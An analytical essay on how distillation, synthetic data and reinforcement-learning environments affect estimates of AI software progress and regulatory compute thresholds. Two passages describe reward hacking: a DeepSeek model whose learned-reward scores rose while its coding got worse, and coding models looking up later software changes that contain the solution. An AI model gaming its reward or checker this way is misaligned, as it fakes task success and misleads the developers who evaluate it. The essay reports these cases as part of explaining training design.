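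If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation reaches a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain training budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up. If the teacher's training is counted, ordinary training with the same total compute always reaches a lower loss than distilling a single student. Busbridge and colleagues think in hindsight that this was to be expected, because otherwise training a second model first would be better than learning directly from the text. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher has other uses or teaches a family of students.

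They also calculated how a lab should divide its compute if it trains the teacher, runs it, and trains the student. With a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP or more and a student of up to about 3 billion parameters, the student's training and the teacher's forward passes should each take about half the compute, and the teacher's training much less. For students above about 10 billion parameters, all three should take roughly equal shares. In these cases, an estimate that counted only the student's training would miss between half and two-thirds of the compute.

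These findings are good evidence that the gain from distillation largely depends on someone else having already trained the teacher. But they concern loss on ordinary web text, which was plentiful. Distillation might do better where suitable text is scarce, or where a program checks the teacher's solutions.

### Catching up and moving ahead

A developer that learns from another company's model spends compute only on writing the data and training the student, because the other company has already trained the generator. That developer really does get the gain of 8.3 in the invented case. The company with the best model has no better model to learn from, so it would have to train the generator itself, and its first student would then save no compute. This is why Ho warns that distillation doesn't raise the highest level.

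The warning applies to distillation by itself. A student model can surpass its teacher if a reliable check removes the teacher's mistakes, or if the student is a stronger learner, for example because it is larger. The latter may explain why some of the students trained by Busbridge and colleagues beat their teachers. Distilled models can also help the leading company indirectly, by serving customers cheaply and leaving more chips free for its next large training run. In these cases, the progress comes from the check, the larger student or the extra compute rather than from distillation itself.

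The distinction is central to the dispute over how Chinese developers keep up with American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Ho wrote in February 2026 that this is less mysterious if software improves several times a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. But distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models catch up with American ones, according to Ho, who cited a recent argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

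Ho's best guess of a 10-fold gain a year implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold in six months. But the 10-fold figure already includes whatever the industry gained from distillation, so it overstates how quickly falling compute needs would let a developer catch up without distillation.

Details of DeepSeek's training give Lambert's side some support. Imitating example answers takes very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, its competitor to o1, on post-training to improve the model's reasoning, which suggests that the company did much more than copy finished answers.

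DeepSeek's hardware is consistent with either explanation. Its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2,048 H800 chips, compared with 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues attribute the small cluster to optimization, but distillation would also have reduced the need for chips. Mertens and colleagues found in a regression that DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. That looks too low for a company that relied heavily on uncounted compute, but small developers use distillation too, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

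If a Chinese model clearly beat every American model its developers could have learned from, they must have added something of their own, because pure imitation could not have taken the model that far. Below that level, it is hard to tell from a finished model where its abilities came from. A developer could measure how much text from American models contributed by training the same model with and without it, but outsiders don't have the data to do so.

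### How regulators count

Some laws use training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model is, and therefore how dangerous it might be. A distilled student is more capable than one would expect from its own training compute, so regulators have to decide what else to count.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act mentions synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward this threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that a developer that trains on synthetic data that isn't public should include the compute used to generate it, even for samples it discarded. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 should count the compute for all 100.

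The guidelines leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. They also leave out the training of any parent model used in distillation and failed experiments with synthetic data. In the full sum, the Commission counts the student's training and, if the text is private, the compute used to write it, and sets s to zero.

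Under its rules, a developer that starts from an existing model's parameters should include the compute that trained them, but one that trains a new model on the existing model's text doesn't have to, even if the result is just as capable.

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed instead to count a computation if it directly updates the model's parameters or produces material tied to the model in training. Under this test, computing a teacher's output probabilities during distillation counts, but generating reusable text doesn't, even if the text is private. They recognized that the Act's mention of synthetic data generation suggests that generating such text should count.

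Their rule is easier to apply, since auditors can't reliably tell which model wrote a dataset or how many drafts it discarded. The Commission's rule gives a better idea of the compute a developer used, but it also creates an odd incentive to publish the data, because doing so can lower the developer's count.

Setting s to zero makes training compute a poorer guide to capability, but counting all of the generator's compute would probably be worse. A weak model that had trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would then exceed the threshold. If a capable student model falls below the threshold, the Act still lets regulators classify it as a systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities.

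The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally covered distilled models without adding the generator's compute to their own. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, or one that a developer distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million, counting only the final training run. Distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output if the smaller model ended up with similar capabilities, so the Act covered some uses of synthetic data.

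Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, at which $5 million would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The clause could therefore apply to distilled models with about a fourteenth of the compute that the main definition required. But it would not have reached most cheap imitators, because the law's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company with a single $6 million distilled model would have been exempt.

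Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but its definitions mention neither synthetic data nor distillation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

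Suppose a large company trains a generator with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write text and 9 × 10²⁴ to train a student that ends up about as capable as the generator. The rules would treat the student as follows:

| Rule | What counts for the student | Does the student cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the text stays private | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, it exceeds 10²⁵ |
| EU, if the company publishes the text | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, unless regulators classify it by capability |
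| New York, original law | About $6.3 million | Yes, as a distilled model above $5 million |
| New York, amended law | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, it is far below 10²⁶ |

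## Reinforcement learning environments as data that a new method made usable

In distillation, the hidden input is a larger model's compute, which outsiders can at least estimate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no larger model, because the model in training writes its own solutions. But the gain comes from combining a training method with a collection of tasks, and each is of little use without the other.

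### One training step on a coding task

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the training in enough detail to follow a single step. For example, a contest problem might ask for a program that finds the longest palindrome in a string.

1. The model reads the problem and writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a program.
2. A test runner tries each program on test cases that the model can't see. A program that passes them all earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
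3. The algorithm, called GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The update makes every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and every token in the others less likely. Limits on the size of the change stop one batch from altering the model too much.

If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one program passed, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

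DeepSeek used 32 problems in each training step, with about 16 attempts at each problem. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version that used reinforcement learning without an imitation stage first, took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

People supplied the problem and a way to check the answer. The model wrote every solution it learned from, and the algorithm adjusted the model's parameters according to whether each solution passed. Models also help create the checks. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their test cases, and had an older model write programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek then used contestants' correct programs to remove faulty tests, and their incorrect programs to select tests that catch real mistakes.

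### Neither part works alone

An environment such as a coding problem with hidden tests contains no solution to imitate, so environments had limited value for training language models before RLVR worked. Labs could use them to evaluate a model. They could also have the model write solutions and train it on the correct ones, as in the early experiment with coding puzzles, but few did this on a large scale.

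RLVR needs tasks to train on and a reliable checker, without which it can make the model worse. DeepSeek had no test for general helpfulness, so it trained another model to score the answers. In one experiment, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. This is reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek therefore used only fixed rules to reward reasoning, and left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't easily tell whether they were correct.

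The method also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, all 16 attempts will fail about 98% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's starting model already solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for school students. *DeepSeek-R1* partly credits the pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't include these on purpose. RLVR therefore built on earlier data progress, and a model trained on the web text of 2019 would probably have produced very few correct answers to reinforce.

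DeepSeek also applied the method to a smaller starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, reports a score of 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 71.0 for R1-Zero in the paper's first version. Other groups trained the same Qwen model with different algorithms and scored between 50.0 and 60.4. The training problems differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but both the starting model and the method seem to matter a great deal.

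An invented example shows how such a dependence affects the accounts. The numbers are compute-equivalent gains over a lab that has neither RLVR nor a large set of environments.

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Without new environments | 1 | 1.5 |
| With new environments | 1.2 | 10 |

The lab gets a gain of 1.2 from the environments alone by training on filtered solutions. It gets a gain of 1.5 from RLVR alone by applying it to the few exercises with known answers that it already has. If the two gains were independent, their joint gain would be 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.8. The actual joint gain is 10, so the interaction factor is 10/1.8, or about 5.6.

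In Patel and Han's grid of recipes and corpora, by contrast, the joint gain was only about a third of the product of the separate gains, because the improvements partly replaced each other. Here, each improvement makes the other useful, and any division of the tenfold gain depends mostly on which one is credited with the 5.6.

The figure of 1.2 for environments alone would probably be higher today, because a lab can now have a strong reasoning model solve the tasks and train a weaker model to imitate its solutions. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B this way on R1's output, the model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 when it was trained with reinforcement learning instead. In interviews for Epoch AI, people at labs and environment companies told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier are especially interested in using environments this way, which lets them avoid large-scale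 reinforcement learning.

### The joint gain from reasoning training

By the end of training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, up from 15.6%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%. The training took about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000.

This took only 3.75% of the pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The whole R1 project took 147,000 GPU hours, or about 5.5% of the pretraining compute. That is well below the roughly 20% that Erben and colleagues estimated for R1's reasoning training.

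Such a large improvement for so little extra compute counts almost entirely as software progress. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its size in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve that predicts the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models from pretraining compute, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they assumed was GPT-4o with reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they estimated that it would have needed about 9 times as much. Comparisons between two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave gains of 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

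Ho and Berg call this an algorithmic improvement, but o1 learned by practising on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Their tenfold gain therefore belongs in the bottom right cell of the invented table, where the lab has both the method and the tasks. We can't infer the other cells from it.

The estimate is rough even as a joint gain. Reasoning models also do better because they write far more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking on as with it off. The Claude results suggest that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would mean roughly a threefold gain from each if the total gain is tenfold. The choice of which models to pair is also partly guesswork, since the companies don't say exactly what changed between versions.

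Gains varied across subjects. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while mathematics scores rose a lot. This would fit if gains depend on tasks with reliable checkers, which are plentiful in mathematics and scarce in fiction. But mathematics may also reward long thinking more than fiction does, so the pattern doesn't prove that the supply of tasks was decisive.

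### The same tasks with different methods

Khatri and colleagues came closer to isolating the method. They spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems for testing and fitted this curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

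The final recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of about 2,500 GPU hours and a B of 1.92. With these values, the model makes half of its gain in the first 2,500 hours and about 93% in the first 10,000, so further practice on the same problems achieves little after that.

Some changes of method raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision, for example, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Such changes are hard to express as compute-equivalent gains because the gain depends on the score at which it is measured. A recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 never reaches 0.55, no matter how much reinforcement learning compute it gets, so at that score the gain from the better recipe is infinite. At 0.45 the gain would be finite and perhaps small.

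The result also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished ScaleRL recipe, including the precision fix, the ceiling stayed within about 0.02 of its usual value, and the removals mainly affected efficiency. Several improvements evidently overlap, like the pretraining improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

A better starting model made a bigger difference than most changes of method. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a ceiling of 0.71 on the same problems and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

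Labs may rarely see these ceilings in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, well after most developers run out of compute. Before that point, a simpler formula fits about as well, with performance rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both formulas predicted performance reliably in mathematics for up to twice the compute used to fit them, but did worse in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' largest test also doubled the compute, from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. The evidence for a ceiling is therefore good in mathematics for this set of problems, but limited elsewhere.

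The curve assumes a fixed set of tasks, so other experiments are needed to show whether new tasks would raise the ceiling.

### The same method with different tasks

Several studies from 2026 changed the environments and kept the training procedure the same. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested variety. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways:

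- On 20,000 synthetic problems of a single type, called induction
- On 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four types
- On 25,000 real problems from programming contests

Spreading the same number of problems over four types improved results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training material. On coding tests, training on the mixture worked about as well as training on real contest problems, and better when each model had ten tries. Variety therefore helps even when the number of tasks and the method stay the same, and synthetic tasks can match human-written ones, at least in coding.

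*EnvFactory* (2026) varied the number of environments instead. It trained models of three sizes in the same way on 50, 75 or 85 synthetic environments for using software tools. Their scores on a tool-use benchmark rose with each increase, but more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. *EnvFactory* presents this as a sign of diminishing returns, possibly because later environments resemble earlier ones. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain was likely even without diminishing returns. Three points over such a narrow range are weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of environments.

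Harder environments can also produce better training data. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing environments harder, partly by adding steps that depend on one another. On one benchmark, this reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 87% to 29%. The researchers then trained smaller models on recorded attempts from either the original or the harder environments, and the harder ones gave better results in all nine comparisons. The share of office tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model completed to the required standard rose from 4% to 11%.

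That study used imitation training rather than reinforcement learning. *EnvHarness* (2026) is even further from RLVR because it changes no parameters and instead uses environments to write advice that the model can look up later. It compares equal numbers of environments from three sources, up to 300 from each, and reports larger gains from environments that target the model's weaknesses than from unmodified ones. Both studies suggest that well-chosen environments are useful under several methods, which makes the environments look more like ordinary data and less like a part of RLVR.

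None of these experiments fills in all four cells of the invented table. That would take a grid like Patel and Han's, but with reinforcement learning methods instead of recipes and environments instead of corpora. Khatri and colleagues varied one of these factors, and the 2026 studies varied the other. Both factors had real effects, but their interaction remains unmeasured.

The value of a set of environments also changes as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees generally wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A hard task can therefore be useless to this year's model, valuable to next year's, and too easy for the one after that. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the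 performance ceiling.

### What labs spend on environments

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* argued in May 2025 that a shortage of useful environments was holding back reinforcement learning. Since then, a market has grown up to supply them. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Some of these companies build copies of websites such as DoorDash, so that models can practise placing orders. Each copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

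Barber and Denain collected other prices around the start of 2026:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract with a lab | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Total spending is much harder to estimate. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing, gives a far lower estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year for Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors.

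The lower figure leaves out other kinds of vendor and the work of Anthropic's own staff. One figure is also a plan, while the other is an outsider's guess. Even the higher figure, $1 billion, is modest compared with the cost of compute. It would be roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2026, which a projection cited by Barber and Denain puts at about $19 billion.

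For a single task, the two costs are closer. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task over its lifetime. It assumes that a lab uses the task in five training runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run. Mechanize, which sells environments, argues that a cheap, badly made task wastes all that compute.

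The estimate is probably too high for a typical task. Mechanize bases the 64 attempts on DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $600, well within the range of prices for the task. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was also a projection of how long attempts would soon become. Still, the basic argument holds, because a lab that saves $500 on a task with a faulty checker can easily waste more than that on computation.

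The need for quality also limits the supply. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important feature of an environment. For example, a model given a coding task may look up the programmers' later changes to the software, which contain the solution. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and managers find it hard to maintain standards as they hire more people to write tasks.

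### From human-built tasks to self-play

The share of human work in an environment varies widely. At the high end, experts write each task and its checker by hand. Labs can also reuse work that people did for other reasons. For example, DeepSeek took about 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used the unit tests to check the repairs.

A program can produce tasks in much larger numbers. DeepSeek's training set included synthetic ciphers, arithmetic puzzles and logic puzzles, all of which a computer can check. *EnvScaler* (2026) does something similar for software tools. It had a Qwen3 model work in 140 synthetic environments, kept about 9,000 of the model's attempts as examples for a smaller model to imitate, and then used reinforcement learning. People still designed the process that produced the environments, but they didn't write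 each one.

In self-play, the learner produces its own challenges. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its neural network started with random parameters and never saw a human game. It learned by repeating a cycle:

1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search explores many possible continuations, guided by these estimates. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
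3. The program plays both sides of a game this way until it ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the actual winner.
5. The improved network guides the next search, which then finds still better moves.

After about three days of training and nearly five million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go were the only outside input to its training data. They served as both the environment and the checker, and they had existed for thousands of years before anyone found a method that could use them so well. Because the program played itself, its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, so it never ran out of tasks of suitable difficulty.

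Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. One model writes short programming problems and solves them. In some problems, the model is given a program and an input and must predict the output. In others, it is given a program and an output and must find an input that would produce it, or is given several inputs and outputs and must write the program. A Python interpreter runs the code to check each answer, much as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. The model gets a higher reward for writing problems that it can solve only some of the time, which discourages trivial and impossible ones.

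A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way, with no human-written problems in its reinforcement learning, did slightly better on average across coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. But it depended on much more outside input than AlphaGo Zero did, because it had already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, without which it could hardly have written a valid program. Its self-play data is therefore harder to call purely algorithmic than AlphaGo Zero's.

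Self-play also works best where a complete set of rules exists and checking answers against them takes little compute. Running a program in a Python interpreter shows whether it gives a certain output, but not whether the problem taught the model anything useful for real software. A model could fill its training data with puzzles that are hard for it but of no interest to people. Spreading problems over four types helped, which suggests that this risk is real, since people had to choose those types.

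Models may eventually build these environments themselves because, as Forethought points out, setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments in which models learn to perform above human level. Labs still rely heavily on human judgement for tasks without a dependable checker, such as writing a good report. DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning on such tasks to a few hundred steps to avoid reward hacking.

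## Arguments over whether synthetic data is algorithmic or data progress

AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games that it generated by playing against itself. These games can be classified as data, since the network trained on them, or as the product of an algorithm, since self-play generated them. Most disagreements about synthetic text take the same form, so a claim that progress was "mostly data" means little unless the writer says what counts as data.

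### Better data as the main source of recent gains

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. According to Millidge, labs' model designs and training methods changed little between 2022 and 2024, while their training text went from barely filtered web pages to material, much of it synthetic, that closely matches the tasks people measure. Millidge considers RLVR the main algorithmic exception, though one that depends heavily on its datasets.

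Ho, writing for Epoch AI, knows of no better argument for the data view than this one, and thinks synthetic data and distillation are its strongest part. But Ho isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. Ho also repeats Millidge's point about spending. Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. That revenue is good evidence that labs expect data to help, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from data.

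In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also counts synthetic data and distillation as data, along with expert demonstrations and filtering. A commenter had listed Kimi K2's rephrased text among its training methods, and Byrnes moved it to the data category when revising the post. Byrnes wants to know whether researchers with a given dataset and given hardware quickly get close to the best possible way of learning from them, or keep finding large improvements for decades. To answer that, Byrnes has to keep anything that changes the dataset out of the algorithmic category.

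The data view also fits how experimenters work. A lab can train a student model on synthetic text with the same code and optimizer that it used for web text. Since only the text changed, the lab can attribute any improvement to it.

### What Llama 2 and Qwen3 can show

Millidge's most concrete evidence is a comparison between Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Millidge considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, and attributes almost all of Qwen3's much better performance to its larger and better-targeted datasets.

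Llama 2 and Qwen3 have similar designs, at least for Qwen3's dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, and Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) describe transformers with the same activation function, type of normalization and way of representing word order. Qwen3 adds QK-Norm, a step that keeps training stable. Its vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2, so each token usually covers more text. The Qwen team also trained its models in three stages, with more science, code and synthetic text in the second.

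A much bigger difference is the amount of training. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so training Qwen3-8B took about 20 times as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Qwen3-8B scores 76.9 on MMLU and the Llama model scores 45.3, but part of that gap comes from the extra compute.

A fairer comparison matches the compute. By the 6ND formula, the largest Llama 2 and one of the smallest Qwen3 models took almost the same amount:

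| | Llama 2 70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 87.8 |

The gap is small on MMLU, a broad exam, and very large on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two teams prompted their models differently on GSM8K, which may explain part of that gap. Still, the pattern supports Millidge's claim that labs matched their training text to particular tasks, since a better architecture would probably have helped more evenly. Gundlach is otherwise sceptical of the data view but finds it more convincing for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

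Comparing models at equal training compute probably understates how much software improved, because models like Qwen3-4B don't make the best use of their compute. Qwen3-4B was trained on about 9,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the ratio that gives the best performance for a given amount of training compute. Developers accept this inefficiency because small models are cheaper to run.

Qwen's results also allow a cleaner comparison, and it favours architecture. Qwen reports that three of its models perform comparably before post-training:

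| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 36 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B have similar architectures but very different training data. For Qwen3, Qwen added trillions of tokens written by older Qwen models, and labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject and educational value to choose a better mixture. Even so, Qwen3-14B needed only about an eighth less training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on the same data as Qwen3-14B but used a mixture-of-experts design, and it needed about a fifth of the compute. This fivefold gain is much larger than the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to such designs. It also suggests that the tenfold reduction Scher found between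 Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B came largely from architecture.

This doesn't refute Millidge. The "comparable" results include some large differences. Qwen3-14B scores about six points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on one group of coding tests and four points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, but eight points lower on difficult science questions. Training a much smaller model on twice as much text also hides part of any gain from better text. And much of the improvement in data since Llama 2 may have come before Qwen2.5. But the comparison shows that the jump from Llama 2 to Qwen3 combines better data with much more compute and, in the mixture-of-experts models, a valuable design change.

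Millidge proposed testing this properly by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han later did this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* and found that data contributed more than recipes, but their comparison of corpora didn't cover synthetic text. Outsiders can't run the experiment on the corpus for Alibaba's Qwen3. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data.

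### Synthetic data as the product of an algorithm

One commenter on Byrnes's post argues instead that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms, so the improvement is algorithmic. The commenter's clearest example is AlphaGo Zero. An improved learning method generated its training games, so it would be odd to say that DeepMind made progress in Go by finding better data.

A second commenter extends the argument to filtering, since a classifier rather than a person picked out the pages in FineWeb-Edu. Well-informed readers also disagree about whether Dario Amodei's widely quoted guess of 4-fold efficiency gains a year includes better data. The commenter had assumed that "compute multipliers", Amodei's term for these gains, obviously included it, and quoted the policy writer Dean Ball reading Amodei the same way. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording points to changes in architecture and engineering.

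The argument works well for AlphaGo Zero because almost nothing went into the games besides the algorithm and the rules of Go. But the textbook chapters a language model writes also depend on the compute that trained it and the enormous amount of human text it learned from, so they can't be credited entirely to an algorithm.

The argument is also too broad, because it counts whatever an algorithm produces as algorithmic progress. Qwen used one model to read text from a large number of PDF documents and another to clean up the result, which produced trillions of extra training tokens. Those tokens would count as algorithmic progress even though people wrote the documents. So would OpenWebText, since a program collected and deduplicated its pages. Almost the only text still classed as data would be what people typed specifically for training, and even that usually passes through a filter.

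The data view has the same problem if applied broadly. In RLVR, a model trains on its own attempts, which are text, and AlphaGo Zero trained on games it played against itself. If every change in what a model trains on is data progress, then both inventions were data progress.

Distinguishing filtering from writing doesn't help much in deciding whether synthetic data is algorithmic or data progress. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a corpus. They treated removing duplicates, filtering by simple rules and rewriting with a language model as three interventions on text quality. For someone preparing a corpus, these are alternative ways of doing the same job, so it would be strange to count the first two as data work and the third as a new algorithm.

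In the discussion with Byrnes, the first commenter conceded that distilling better and better teachers into students of a fixed size mostly measures improvements in data. They said students that learn from synthetic reasoning traces might be an exception, but didn't explain why a worked solution should count differently from any other text a teacher writes.

### Counting both as software

Ho avoids the problem by grouping better algorithms and better data together as software progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also count synthetic data as software, along with training algorithms and ways of using more compute when a model runs. The main advantage of this broad category is that it matches what the trend studies measure, so dividing it further requires evidence that those studies don't contain.

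But forecasters can't tell from a single total whether its parts will keep growing. Ho clearly thinks the parts matter, since much of the essay is about how far better data and scale-dependent inventions explain the total.

The first commenter ended up close to Ho's position on reinforcement learning. They still regard the shift to RLVR as largely algorithmic progress, but they concede that it made RL environments usable as a new kind of training data, and that algorithmic and data progress can no longer be clearly distinguished there. They are right about the joint gain, but researchers can still measure how much the algorithm or the data adds when the other stays fixed.

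### Three tests

Much of the disagreement comes from people applying different tests without saying so:

1. **Origin.** What produced the gain? The commenters who call synthetic data algorithmic rely on this test.
2. **Copying.** What would a rival need in order to reproduce the gain, a description of the method or the dataset itself? Byrnes comes close to this test in pointing out that proprietary data improves efficiency for the companies that have it.
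3. **Freezing.** What remains if developers keep using today's generator and never improve it? The dispute over whether distillation gives one jump or a continuing gain turns on this.

The tests give different answers for different kinds of synthetic data:

| | Origin | Copying | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | Human writing and a rewriting method | Mostly the method | Nearly all of the gain remains |
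| Distilled reasoning traces | A stronger model | The traces, or access to the model | Students level off near the generator's ability |
| Self-play | The learning method and the rules | The method | The learner soon levels off |

For rephrased text, the copying test suggests that the gain is algorithmic. Niklaus and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter generator was usually good enough, so a rival with a web crawl, a suitable prompt and a small public model could get most of the benefit. The rival might also want a generator with special training, since SmolLM2 did much better than another model of its size. Before anyone had released a competent rewriting model, however, a rival would have needed the finished text, so the same gain would have looked like data progress.

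Freezing the generator does little harm here because it can rewrite new pages as well as before. The supply of pages worth rewriting is more likely to be the limit.

Reasoning traces are a very different case. The method is easy to describe. A stronger model solves problems, and its correct solutions become training data. A rival who knows the method but has neither the stronger model nor its solutions can't do much with it. Qwen used a related method for its small models, training them to match the output probabilities of its large ones. This gave better results than putting each small model through the full four-stage post-training, and took a tenth of the GPU hours. Others can repeat the process because Qwen has published the large models. Without them, a full description would have been far less useful.

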